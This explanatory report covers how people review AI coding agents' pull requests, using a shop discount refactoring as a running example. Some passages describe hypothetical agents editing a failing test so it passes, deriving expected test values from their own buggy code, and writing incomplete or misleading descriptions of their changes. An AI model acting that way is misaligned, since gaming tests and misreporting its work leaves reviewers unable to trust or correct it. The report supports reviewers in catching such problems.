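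An early version of the data also contained many errors. In a sample of 100 remarks, 19% were not real remarks. The researchers had traced 71% to the right code and 9% definitely to the wrong code, and the rest were uncertain. They then cleaned the data, but the 1% still covers only what the original reviewers noticed, so the skipped code could contain a higher share of all defects.

### Defects outside the highlight

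Highlighting keeps every line visible, which seems safer than hiding lines, but it may still make defects in the unmarked lines harder to find. Baum and colleagues argue that highlights help because reviewers can think hard about the highlighted parts and process the rest more automatically. If so, the time saved comes from reading the unmarked lines less carefully.

The closest evidence is another experiment by Spadini and colleagues, which Fregnan and colleagues summarize. Participants reviewed code that already had a comment pointing out one bug. The comment reminded them of a kind of bug that developers don't usually look for. The researchers had expected it to make participants look for similar bugs and overlook other kinds, but this didn't happen.

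This is reassuring about comments from colleagues, but it may not apply to a tool that highlights parts of the whole diff. Reviewers can easily assume that unhighlighted lines are safe, which a comment about one bug doesn't imply about the other lines. The comment was also correct, while a risk model will sometimes mark harmless lines and miss a defect. A test would need planted defects inside and outside the highlights, and some highlights on correct code.

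The same concern applies to agents' diffs, including those where Meta ranks regions for reviewers (discussed in the next section). If a tool highlighted the new function call in checkout.py but not the code in discounts.py, because that code looked like it had only been moved, the reviewer would have less reason to check the condition than if the tool had highlighted nothing.

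## Summaries and statements of intent

The description at the top of a pull request can also shape where a reviewer looks, because it gives her an idea of what she will find in the code. It may cover what changed, why it changed, or both. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a programmer who adds a five-second timeout to a call to an outside service. The summary is that the call now has a timeout, and the intent is to stop the application from hanging when the service doesn't respond.

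A reviewer can check a summary against the diff, but to check a statement of intent she needs the original request, the person who made it or some other source. For the discount change, a complete summary would be "Moves the discount function to discounts.py, renames it and ends the discount for orders of exactly 100". She would learn from it that the behaviour changes, but not whether the shop's owner wanted that.

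In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026), Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli collected 22 guides for programmers, many of which recommend stating the reason for a change as well as explaining the code. They then analysed about 80,000 pull requests from 2019 or earlier and found that 55% explained the code. They left reasons out of the analysis because the language model that labelled the descriptions was right only 30% of the time when it detected one.

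Pull requests had 12–20% higher odds of acceptance when the description explained the code, and 64–72% higher odds when the author asked for a particular kind of feedback. Careful authors may write both better descriptions and better code, so the descriptions may not have caused the difference.

### When an agent describes its own change

The shop's agent described its pull request as "Move discount logic to its own module", which is true but incomplete. A reviewer who checks the diff against that description will look for the deleted function, the new file and the updated call. She will find all three and have no particular reason to compare the condition in the deleted function with the one in the new file.

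A fuller description could mislead the reviewer more. If the agent accidentally changed a discount threshold while moving the code, "Moves the discount logic without changing its behaviour" would be false, and "Corrects the discount threshold" would make the mistake look deliberate. If the agent misunderstood the task, its description may repeat the misunderstanding, so the code and the description match but are both wrong. The developer who assigned the task can compare them with what she asked for, but a colleague who never saw the request depends more on the description.

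Programmers report being wary of agents' descriptions. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners to rank eight review activities by time spent, with 1 being the most. Understanding the intent from the description fell from an average rank of 2.98 for pull requests by people to 4.01 for those by AI, while running the code rose from 5.98 to 4.91. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." These are self-reports, though, and a reviewer who spends little time on a description may still be influenced by it.

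### Descriptions that don't match the diff

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They gave each description a score from 0 to 1:

*similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type*

Gong and colleagues scored how well each pull request's description matched its changes, using a score with three parts. The first part, scope, measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The second measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, actually changed. The third measures whether its wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. They counted a score below 0.61 as a mismatch, and 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, fell below it.

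The weights determine which mismatches the score can detect. A description that mentions new tests when no test file changed could get 0 for file types, which limits its total to 0.6, so it is flagged as a mismatch. A description that is far too short for the change but otherwise fine still gets at least 0.7 and passes. The discount description would pass easily, because the score doesn't measure what the code does.

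Two people also read 600 of the pull requests. About 74% of those the score had flagged were clear mismatches, but the score had flagged only 55% of all the clear mismatches in the sample. The true share of mismatched pull requests could therefore be well above 1.7%, especially if small omissions count as mismatches.

Gong and colleagues classified 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description listed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. For refactorings, omissions were the most common problem, at 40.5%. The researchers had used the score to help select these cases, so the percentages probably overstate the share of mismatches that the score detects best.

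People merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. GitHub Copilot had opened 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and people merged only eight of those. Without Copilot's pull requests, the figures are about 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". This advice suggests that many flagged pull requests were unfinished attempts, which nobody would merge whatever the description. The gap remained after adjustments for agent, task type and change size, but these don't account for unfinished work.

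The link with delay is weaker. Flagged pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, and the others took 16.0 hours. But in the breakdown by agent, which covers 112 of the 115 flagged pull requests that people merged, no agent's average exceeds 38.6 hours. The other three pull requests must have raised the overall average considerably.

A merge also doesn't show that anyone read or believed the description. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in the collection that Gong and colleagues used.

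*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compares the style of agents' descriptions in the same collection. It counts features such as headings, lists, code blocks and polite phrases, but doesn't check whether the descriptions are accurate. The table combines its results with the mismatch rates from Gong and colleagues.

| Agent | Description style | Merged | Median time until merged or closed | Mismatches |
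|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | 0.02 hours | 0.8% |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 0.90 hours | 4.5% |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 59.0% | 1.95 hours | 0.9% |
| Devin | Few headings or lists | 53.8% | 8.91 hours | 0.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | 43.0% | 13.0 hours | 8.7% |

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that clear organization may help reviewers understand a change more quickly. But 0.02 hours is just over a minute, hardly enough time to read a description and a diff, so many Codex users had probably decided to merge before the pull request existed. Codex also made smaller changes than the other agents, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its style from the effects of its code or its users. Devin's low merge rate can't be due to the kind of mismatches Gong and colleagues measured, because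 Devin had the fewest.

### Comparing the change with the request

A reviewer can rely less on the agent's description by comparing the diff with the original request, as some participants in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study did with the prompt. Meta's ARCTIC system automates this comparison. Maddila and colleagues, who developed it, describe four steps, all of which use language models:

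1. **Infer the intent.** A model reads the conversation between the developer and the agent, the title and summary of the change, and any plans or linked tasks. It doesn't see the code, because it might then treat whatever the agent did as what the developer wanted.
2. **Describe the diff.** An agent turns the code changes into a numbered list of tasks without seeing the conversation or the written summary. Maddila and colleagues call this backtranslation.
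3. **Score the divergence.** A model compares the list with the intent and assigns a "drift" score from 0 to 100, grouped into five categories. Unmet requests raise the score, as do unrequested changes that are risky or clearly out of scope. Helpful extras don't.
4. **Rank regions for scrutiny.** A component called Spotlight proposes parts of the diff that may contain problems, checks each proposal, and shows the most serious few with an explanation.

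For the discount change, the first step should produce two intents, to move the function and to rename it. If the second step lists "changes the threshold from at least 100 to more than 100", the third can flag it as a change nobody requested. But if the second step lists only "moves the discount function and renames it", the drift score will be close to 0 and will reassure the reviewer even though the threshold changed. Maddila and colleagues tested the final scores but not how often the task lists omit a small edit.

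The first step can also take in the agent's own account, because the conversation includes the agent's replies and the agent may have written the title and summary. If the agent wrote "Corrects the discount threshold" there, ARCTIC might treat the correction as something the developer wanted.

On 121 diffs, ARCTIC's inferred intents scored an F1 of 0.86 against intents written by a member of the research team. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Another language model decided which intents matched, so the score depends partly on those decisions.

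For drift, Maddila and colleagues compared ARCTIC's categories with human ratings of 118 diffs, using quadratic weighted kappa:

*kappa = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance*

An error of one category counts as 1, an error of two as 4, and an error of four as 16. The agreement score was 0.907, so the weighted disagreement was about 9% of what chance would produce. The score is high even though ARCTIC chose the same category in only 64.4% of cases, because small errors add little to the weighted disagreement. ARCTIC recognized the best and worst diffs well but correctly placed only about a third of those with moderate or significant drift. The sample had similar numbers of diffs in every category, so agreement could be lower in everyday use if most diffs have little drift.

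Spotlight's results are much weaker. The test included 208 diffs in which human reviewers had identified a real problem. At least one of Spotlight's top five regions was in the right place for only 9.8% of these diffs. Maddila and colleagues describe this as a 3.3-fold improvement over Meta's existing AI reviewer, which scored 3.0%.

Spotlight flagged 58% of the 208 problematic diffs, while the older tool flagged 24%. Judging from the scores for the full set of 298, Spotlight also flagged about 38% of the 90 diffs without known problems, compared with about 5% for the older tool. Much of its apparent advantage comes from flagging more diffs of both kinds. Because Spotlight missed 42% of the problematic diffs, the lack of a warning is poor evidence that a change is safe.

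This matters because ARCTIC lets some authors approve their own changes. If drift is low and Spotlight finds nothing, the author can confirm that the change is correct and merge it without a colleague reviewing it first. Meta introduced the system gradually in spring 2026, partly through an opt-in programme for teams.

During the rollout, developers approved 101 of the 112 inferred intents they rated. Maddila and colleagues also examined 193 cases in which an author had revised a change with a drift score above 25. The 94 authors who used an interface that displayed the score reduced it by 5.76 points more than the other 99. The p-value was 0.026 in a one-sided test, or about 0.05 in the more usual two-sided test. Authors chose which interface to use, so those who saw the score may already have been more careful. A lower score on ARCTIC's own scale also doesn't necessarily mean fewer defects.

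Meta attributed no defects to the self-reviewed changes. This is weak evidence of safety, because the changes were recent and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Developers later undid 0.33% of the self-reviewed changes, about twice the 0.17% rate for ordinary ones, although 0.33% could be a single change out of 300. An independent evaluation would be more convincing, but Meta can't release the data.

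### Experiments with right and wrong explanations

A search found no controlled study that compares how many defects people catch in agents' changes when the summary is accurate, incomplete or wrong. The closest experiments used other tasks or measured other outcomes.

The most relevant study is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether something is true when the program runs, such as "assert discount_rate(100) == 0.10" for the shop. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall. Like assertions, the sentences in a summary are claims about what the code does, so reviewers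 may find false summaries similarly hard to recognize.

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested business users on explanations of data-analysis code. The researchers controlled the quality of the explanations and gave participants an incentive to distrust the AI. They concluded that people may judge such work more reliably from something other than ordinary language. For a spreadsheet, that could mean showing intermediate results in extra columns.

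In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject a code change, with different amounts of explanation. They followed the recommendation most often when the explanation was moderately detailed, and their stated trust did not predict whether they followed it. The experiment didn't vary explanation and correctness together, so it can't show whether explanations help people notice bad advice. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as the work of a person or an AI made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

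Information that people see before the code can also influence their judgement of it. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) cites an experiment by Wyrich and colleagues in which a made-up understandability score strongly affected participants' own ratings of the code. The 2022 study tested the effect of a description shown before the code. Both studies measured opinions about the code rather than defects found, so they support the concern about misleading descriptions only indirectly.

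The form of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made the mistake obvious, for example by highlighting where the AI's route crossed a wall. A code summary could make mistakes similarly obvious by stating the effect of each behavioural change. The shop's developer would probably object if she read "Orders of exactly 100 no longer get the discount", but she would have to work out that effect herself if the summary said "Updates the comparison in discount_rate".

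## Test results, run-time behaviour and effects on unchanged code

A reviewer can also learn what a change does by running the program. In many projects, a server automatically runs the tests when someone opens a pull request and displays the result next to the diff.

A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. Suppose the shop has two tests for its discount:

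```python
assert discount_rate(99) == 0.0
assert discount_rate(101) == 0.10
```

Both pass on the agent's version. They would also have passed on the old function, apart from its name:

| Order total | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.0 |
| 101 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The passing tests add to the diff by showing that the new file loads, the function runs, and two prices are right. But only a test at 100 would expose the change.

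### Coverage and mutation testing

Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests, and a team can calculate it for the changed lines alone. In the shop's case, the test at 99 runs the condition and the last line, and the test at 101 runs the condition and the line that returns 0.10. Together they cover every line of the new function but miss the defect. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because passing tests give no evidence about a line that never ran.

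Mutation testing checks whether the tests would notice a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small alteration, and runs the tests on every copy. The altered copies are called mutants. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant, and if they all pass, the mutant survives. Here are four mutants of the agent's condition, "total > 100":

| Mutant | Test at 99 | Test at 101 | Outcome |
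|---|---|---|---|
| total < 100 | Fails | Fails | Killed |
| total == 100 | Passes | Fails | Killed |
| total > 101 | Passes | Fails | Killed |
| total >= 100 | Passes | Passes | Survives |

The tests kill three of the four, for a mutation score of 75%. The survivor is the shop's original condition. Because it survived, the reviewer knows that no test distinguishes ">" from ">=", but she still has to find out which one the shop wants. Some survivors need no action because they behave exactly like the program they came from. No tool can recognize all of these, for the reason given earlier about comparing programs, so a person may have to check them.

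### When the agent writes the tests

Suppose the developer sees the surviving mutant and asks the agent for a test at 100. If the agent takes the expected value from its own code, it will write this:

```python
assert discount_rate(100) == 0.0
```

All three tests pass, coverage is still complete, and the mutation score rises to 100%. The price is still wrong, and anyone who later restores ">=" will see a test fail. Coverage and mutation testing measure how thoroughly the tests check the code, but neither checks whether the expected values are right, so someone who knows the shop's rule has to supply them.

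An agent can also edit a test that already exists. If the project had a test at 100, the agent's version would fail it, and the agent might "fix" the test:

```diff
-    assert discount(100) == 0.10
+    assert discount_rate(100) == 0.0
```

The defect is clearest in these two lines of the pull request, but only a reviewer who reads the test file will see them. A refactoring shouldn't require a new expected value, so she has good reason to question this one. She can also run the old tests on the new code, changing only the function's name.

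Programmers say they give tests less weight when an AI wrote the change. Rahman and colleagues asked survey respondents what most often convinces them that they have checked a pull request enough to approve it. For human-written changes, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour and 28.5% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning. Yet more respondents said they would run or inspect tests to check complicated logic in AI-written changes (65.0%) than in human-written ones (52.1%). These answers are compatible, since a reviewer who runs tests for the values 99 and 101 might then try 100 herself.

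Of the 158 respondents who described AI-written changes as harder to approve, 25 mentioned weak or misleading tests and other evidence, while 64 mentioned missing knowledge of the project. When respondents couldn't verify part of a change in time, 19.4% said they would block approval of a human-written change, compared with 43.9% for an AI-written one.

These results are again self-reported. Answering the same questions about both kinds of change may have encouraged respondents to report a difference, although half gave the same answer both times when asked what convinces them to approve a change.

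### Reading the tests first

The test-first experiment mentioned earlier, from *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019), suggests that reviewers could catch more bad tests by starting with the tests. The participants were 92 developers, most with several years of professional experience. They reviewed one or two changes to JPacman, the arcade game that di Biase and colleagues also used. One change added a feature, the other was a refactoring, and both included tests. Together, the two changes contained nine bugs and five maintainability problems, nearly all planted.

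One group's review page opened with the tests and another's with the production code (the program itself). Both groups could switch between the two with a button. A third group saw only the production code.

| Average result | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems found in tests | 18% | 13% | – |
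| Maintainability problems found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Review time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Participants who began with the tests found more than twice as large a share of the bugs in the tests as other participants did, but fewer maintainability problems in the production code. Both differences were statistically significant, but the differences in production bugs found and review time were not. The paper reports 154 reviews in the text but more than 180 in a table, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

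For an agent's pull request, the trade may be worthwhile. A wrong expected value in a test is itself a bug, and it can keep every later test run from catching a bug in the production code. Test files also need attention in general. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) cites an earlier finding that they are at least as prone to defects as production files.

But few programmers work this way. In a separate survey of 103 developers, Spadini and colleagues found that 18% always or almost always start with the tests and 40% never or almost never do. Many wanted to see the real change first or followed the order of their review tool. Those who liked starting with the tests mostly valued them as a short overview of what the code should do. That benefit depends on good tests, and the shop's edited test would give a reviewer the wrong idea of the rule unless she noticed the deleted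 line.

### Running both versions

A tool can run the old and new code on the same input and show the reviewer whatever differs, so no one has to specify the expected result. *Augmenting Diffs With Runtime Information* (Etemadi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes Collector-Sahab, a tool that does this for Java.

The tool needs a test that runs at least part of the changed code. It runs this test on both versions and records the values of variables at the unchanged lines of the edited method, and the method's return value. It then looks for values that occurred at a given line in only one version, and adds the first such value from each version to the diff. In one example, a note beside the edited line shows that the variable "j" was 27 only in the original version and 24 only in the new one.

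Suppose the agent had edited a Java version of the discount function in place. If a test used 100, the note would list 0.10 as a return value seen only in the old version and 0.0 as one seen only in the new version. If the tests used only 99 and 101, there would be no note.

By the paper's definitions, there would also be no note if a single test tried 99, 100 and 101. Both versions would return 0.0 and 0.10 at least once each, and the note depends on which values occurred, not on which input produced them. The tool also compares whole sets of variables, which would reveal the difference, but it writes those results to a text file for other programs. A plain list of inputs with the old and new result for each, like the table at the start of this section, would help a reviewer more.

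Some values, such as random numbers, change every time a program runs. To filter them out, Collector-Sahab can run each version three times and keep only the values that appear in all three runs. It also ignores file paths, which vary between computers.

The tool found a difference for 555 of 584 patches (95%) that automatic repair tools had written for known bugs. These patches came with tests that expose the bug, so there was usually a difference to find. Etemadi and colleagues also tried the tool on 50 ordinary commits from ten open-source projects, each changing one method that existing tests covered. It ran on 48 of them and found a lasting difference in 17, only random differences in 13 and none in 18. In roughly two thirds of these commits, the project's own tests ran the changed code without revealing a lasting difference, so a reviewer who sees no note can't conclude that the behaviour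 stayed the same.

Eight people rated the usefulness of the notes from Collector-Sahab and an older tool, DiDiffff, on a scale from 1 to 5. The four professionals gave Collector-Sahab a median of 3.3 and DiDiffff 2.3, while the four students gave Collector-Sahab 2.3 and DiDiffff 3.3. The paper concludes that developers find the idea useful and promising, but these scores give that conclusion only weak support. Nobody measured whether the notes helped people find defects.

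A tool can also generate the inputs. For the shop, it could run both versions on every whole-number total from 0 to 200 and report the one where the results differ. Random totals would work less well, because a random total between 0.00 and 200.00 is exactly 100.00 only about once in 20,000 tries. It would be better to take limits from the code, here 100, and test that number and the values on either side.

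The main difficulty with generated inputs is false alarms. If the shop's owner had asked to end the discount at 100, the tool would report the same difference, even though it would not be a defect. Every difference is worth checking after a refactoring, but most may be intended when the change adds a feature. If 18 of 20 reported differences are intended, 90% of the warnings are false alarms, and the developer may stop reading them before she reaches the other two.

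### Effects outside the diff

*Aiding Code Change Understanding with Semantic Change Impact Analysis* (Hanam, Holmes and Mesbah, 2019) points out that a change can also affect code that nobody edited, which is a problem for review. Change impact analysis is meant to find the unchanged code that a change may affect.

The usual starting point is a call graph, in which each function is a node with arrows to the functions it calls. To find what a change may affect, a tool follows the arrows backwards from the changed function to its callers, then to their callers, and so on. Suppose three functions at the shop use the discounted price: one prints invoices, one adds up monthly sales, and one insures parcels worth more than 500. The home page also has a banner that reads "10% off orders of 100 or more".

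| Unchanged part | Found through the call graph | Affected by the change |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly sales | Yes | Yes |
| Parcel insurance | Yes | No |
| Home page banner | No | Yes |

The insurance is a spurious effect, because an order that costs 100 instead of 90 is still far below 500. The banner is a missed effect. It is now false, but it doesn't call the discount function, so no arrow leads to it. In this example, precision and recall are both two out of three.

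Tools that predict the effects of a code change often have to trade missed effects against false alarms. A tool that follows only direct callers produces a shorter list but misses effects further away, while one that follows every possible call can flag half the program. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (2018) compares how four types of call graph handle this trade-off. It makes artificial changes to the code, called mutants, and compares the predicted effects with the tests that actually fail.

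A tool can also shorten the list by checking whether the edit changes what the code does. If the agent had only rewritten "total >= 100" as "100 <= total", a tool that could prove the two equivalent would not need to flag any callers. *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* (2016) reports that this kind of reasoning reduced the amount of flagged code in tests that included 164 real changes to five C projects. The programs were small, with at most about 6,200 lines. The paper uses the amount of flagged code as a proxy for reviewers' effort, so it doesn't show that they would understand a change better.

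Call graphs can also organize the diff itself. In *CG-Diff*, Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova (2026) present a tool that shows each changed function followed by the changed functions it calls, even if they are in different files. In a sample of 15 pull requests with many calls between changed functions, they identified 110 cases where they judged that a reviewer would need to read the called function to understand the caller. In 58 of these, the two functions were in different files.

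Seven developers reviewed one pull request with CG-Diff and another on GitHub. Gyawali and colleagues found that CG-Diff helped the developers get an overview and move around with less scrolling and searching. But some functions appeared in several places, which could be disorienting, and changes outside functions were easier to overlook. The tool may also suit only some pull requests. In about 40% of 7,490 pull requests from popular Python projects, calls linked at least half of the changed functions. CG-Diff doesn't search for affected code outside the change, so it would not lead a reviewer to the shop's invoices.

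Reviewers sometimes draw on their own knowledge of code outside the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing file, function or other item outside the change. One reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function", which referred to code in a file the agent hadn't touched. When the study looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched, so coincidence explains little of the 6.5%.

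The true share is probably higher. In a sample checked by hand and by a model, about 82% of the references detected on agents' pull requests were correct, but the method found only about 59% of the references that existed. Adjusting for both errors gives roughly 9%, but this is a loose estimate because the sample contained few missed references. Such comments were more common in larger projects, for both people's and agents' pull requests.

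In most of these comments, the reviewer points the author to something to reuse, follow or update. The comments are a poor measure of how often a change affects other code, because a reviewer can only mention what she knows about, and she may never have noticed, for example, the banner on the shop's home page.

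## Changes that ordinary diff views leave out

A diff view can leave out changes that the agent made, as well as content that nobody edited. A display rule may hide a change, lines of text may be unable to express it, or it may happen outside the two versions that the tool compares.

### Large, generated and reformatted files

Very long diffs slow down the browser, so review platforms limit how much they display. The table gives the limits for GitHub, GitLab and Atlassian's Bitbucket, according to GitHub's *Repository limits*, GitLab's *Diff limits administration* and Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs*.

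| Limit | GitHub | GitLab (default) | Bitbucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in a diff | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Lines in a diff | 20,000 | 50,000 | 8,000 |
| Size of a diff | 1 MB | 200 KB | – |
| Lines for one file | 20,000 | – | 2,000 |
| Size for one file | 500 KB | – | 100 KB |

GitHub's limits page still gives a limit of 300 files. The figure of 1,000 comes from *Pull request files changed public preview experience September 11 updates* (2025) and applies to a new view, which became the default with *Improved pull request files changed page on by default* (2026). GitLab's figures apply to installations that organizations run themselves, where an administrator can change them.

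Files can disappear from view well before a diff reaches these limits. GitHub automatically loads only 400 lines or 20 KB per file, and the reviewer has to load anything longer. GitLab collapses files once a diff reaches 10% of a limit, which by default means 100 files, 5,000 lines or 20 KB (about 500 lines at 40 characters each). She can expand collapsed files, but a diff over the full limit is marked "Too large" and she can't open it in the browser. To check what she missed, she can download the branch and run Git's diff command with the "--stat" option, which lists every changed file and its number of changed lines.

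GitHub's new view shows some large pull requests one file at a time, so pricing.py and discounts.py would never be on screen together. Another mode displays all the files but keeps only part of the diff loaded in the browser, and GitHub warns that the browser's search may then miss text. A reviewer who searches for "discount(" and finds nothing can't be sure that no calls to the old function remain. By February 2026, GitHub had limited this partial loading to the largest pull requests (*Improved pull request files changed February 5 updates*, 2026).

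Platforms also hide generated files, which a program writes from other files. GitLab collapses several common types by default because, according to its *Changes in merge requests* page, they rarely need review. One type is minified JavaScript, a compressed copy of a website's code that browsers download instead of the readable version. If the agent corrects the readable code but doesn't rebuild the compressed copy, the diff looks right but customers still get the old behaviour. Expanding the file helps little because hardly anyone can read it. A better check is to regenerate the file and see whether it matches the submitted copy.

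A project can use a settings file called .gitattributes, which GitHub and GitLab support, to mark which files count as generated. Changes to .gitattributes deserve attention because they affect what later reviewers see.

Reviewers hide some changes themselves. GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* describes filters for deleted files and files already viewed, and an option to ignore whitespace, meaning spaces, tabs and line breaks. Ignoring whitespace is useful when an agent has reformatted a file, but in Python the indentation determines which lines belong to a condition:

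```diff
 def discount_rate(total):
     if total >= 100:
         return 0.10
-    return 0.0
+        return 0.0
```

The last line is now inside the "if" block and never runs, because the function has already returned 0.10. For an order of 50, the function returns nothing, and the price calculation will probably fail. If the reviewer ignores whitespace, this diff is empty. Ignoring whitespace is therefore safer for a first reading than for the final one, at least in languages where indentation matters.

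### Changes that lines of text can't express

Some changes appear in the file list but have no readable hunk, or one that contains only a reference to something else.

| Change | What the reviewer sees | What is missing | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary file, such as a compiled program | A note that the file changed | The change itself | Opening both versions in suitable software, or rebuilding the file |
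| File permission | "old mode 100644", "new mode 100755" | An explanation that the computer may now run the file as a program | Git's "--summary" option, which lists mode changes |
| Link to another repository | Two commit identifiers | All the edits between those commits | Git's "--submodule=diff" option |
| Dependency lock file | New version numbers and checksums | The outside code they refer to | Comparing the two releases of the package |

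A line-based diff can't compare the contents of a binary file because the file isn't organized into lines. Review tools can display some formats, such as images, but reviewers need specialized software to see many other changes, including changes to hidden formulas in a spreadsheet (covered in a later section).

A submodule is a link to a particular commit of another repository, which Git places in a folder of the project. Pointing the link at a different commit changes only one line but can bring in months of other people's work. Git can show this change as just the two commit names, a list of the commits between them, or a full diff.

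Lock files are more common. A project usually lists the outside packages it needs, and those packages need others. The lock file records the exact version of each one so that every computer installs the same code. Suppose the shop's website uses an imaginary package called money-format, and the agent updates it. In simplified form, the lock file changes like this:

```diff
 "money-format": {
-  "version": "2.3.1",
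-  "integrity": "sha512-Qm9..."
+  "version": "2.4.0",
+  "integrity": "sha512-x7T..."
 }
```

These lines may represent thousands of changed lines in the package. If version 2.4.0 rounds half a cent down instead of up, some prices change without any edit to the shop's own code. The "integrity" value is a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents. The installer uses it to confirm that it downloaded the expected file, but a match doesn't show whether the file is safe or correct.

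GitLab collapses lock files and other generated files by default. The GitLab proposal *Provide a means to mark files as generated, vendored, docs, etc* argued that they are often very large, full of random-looking changes and tiring to review. That is true of the text, but it is still useful to know which packages changed. GitHub has a separate view that lists new and changed dependencies and shows whether their versions contain known vulnerabilities. The reviewer can use it to spot a new package and ask whether the task required it. The view doesn't show vulnerabilities that nobody has reported, or changes in how a package rounds numbers. To find those, she needs the package's release notes, its source code or a test of the shop's prices.

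Displayed text can also differ from what a machine reads. GitHub puts a warning on files with "hidden or bidirectional Unicode text" and advises opening them in an editor that reveals the hidden characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* recommends safeguards for programming languages and editors.

### Which two versions the tool compares

While the agent works on its branch (a separate line of commits), other people may change the main version. In this graph, each letter is a commit, and the agent started from B:

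```text
A---B---C---D      main
     \
      E---F        agent's branch
```

Suppose a colleague raises the discount in pricing.py from 10% to 15% in C, and in D she adds gift_cards.py, which calls the function "discount". Meanwhile, the agent moves and renames that function in E and F.

A two-point comparison, written "main..branch" in Git, compares D with F. It lists gift_cards.py as deleted because the file exists in D but not in F, even though the agent never touched it. A merge-base comparison, written "main...branch" with three dots, compares B, the closest common ancestor of the two branches, with F, so it shows only the agent's work. Pull requests on GitHub use this method, as GitHub's *Branches* explains.

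The merge-base comparison is easier to review, but it leaves out C and D. The reviewer sees 0.10 in both the deleted function and the new one, but can't see that the current rate is 15% or that gift_cards.py calls a function the agent has removed. Git can merge gift_cards.py without a conflict because only one side edited it, but the program then fails when a customer uses a gift card.

A project can catch this by testing the combined version before merging. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a strict setting that requires the agent's branch to include the latest main version before its tests count. A merge queue does the same by testing each change with the latest main version and any changes ahead of it in the queue. Either method catches the problem only if a test covers gift cards.

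GitLab's documentation describes a comparison with the latest commit on the main branch, meant to leave out changes that main already contains. That commit presumably has to be compared with a trial merge of the two branches, since comparing it directly with the latest commit on the proposed branch would show a colleague's additions to main as deletions.

### Edits made while merging

The change to pricing.py causes a conflict, because the colleague edited a function that the agent deleted. Someone has to decide what the merged file should contain. That may be an agent too, since GitHub's *Ask @copilot to resolve merge conflicts on pull requests* announces this as a feature. Suppose the agent merges main into its branch, creating commit M, and resolves the conflict by keeping its own version:

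```text
A---B---C---D        main
     \       \
      E---F---M      agent's branch
```

The discount is now 10% again, and the colleague's increase is lost. A reviewer might open M to check how the agent resolved the conflict. For a merge, Git normally prints a combined diff, which compares the result with both parents. According to Git's *Diff options*, the compressed form omits hunks where the result matches one parent's version. M's versions of pricing.py and discounts.py are the same as F's, so the combined diff shows nothing for either file.

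The pull request's main diff does reveal it. D is now the merge base, so the tool compares D with M:

```diff
pricing.py
-def discount(total):
-    if total >= 100:
-        return 0.15
-    return 0.0

discounts.py
+def discount_rate(total):
+    if total > 100:
+        return 0.10
+    return 0.0
```

A reviewer who approved the change at F has to look again to notice this. Git's "--remerge-diff" option shows the resolution more directly. It repeats the merge automatically and shows how the recorded result differs from the automatic one, including any text the person or agent chose or added.

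### Commits pushed after approval

An approval applies to the version the reviewer read, but authors often push more commits afterwards. An agent might respond to a late comment about a variable name by rewriting the whole function. If the earlier approval still counts, the author can merge the new version without anyone reading it.

GitHub can dismiss such stale approvals if the project turns on that setting. When someone approves, GitHub records the state of the diff. If a later push, an update from main or the merge of a related pull request changes that diff, GitHub removes the approval and blocks merging until someone approves again. In the example, M changes the deleted line from 0.10 to 0.15, so the approval given at F no longer counts.

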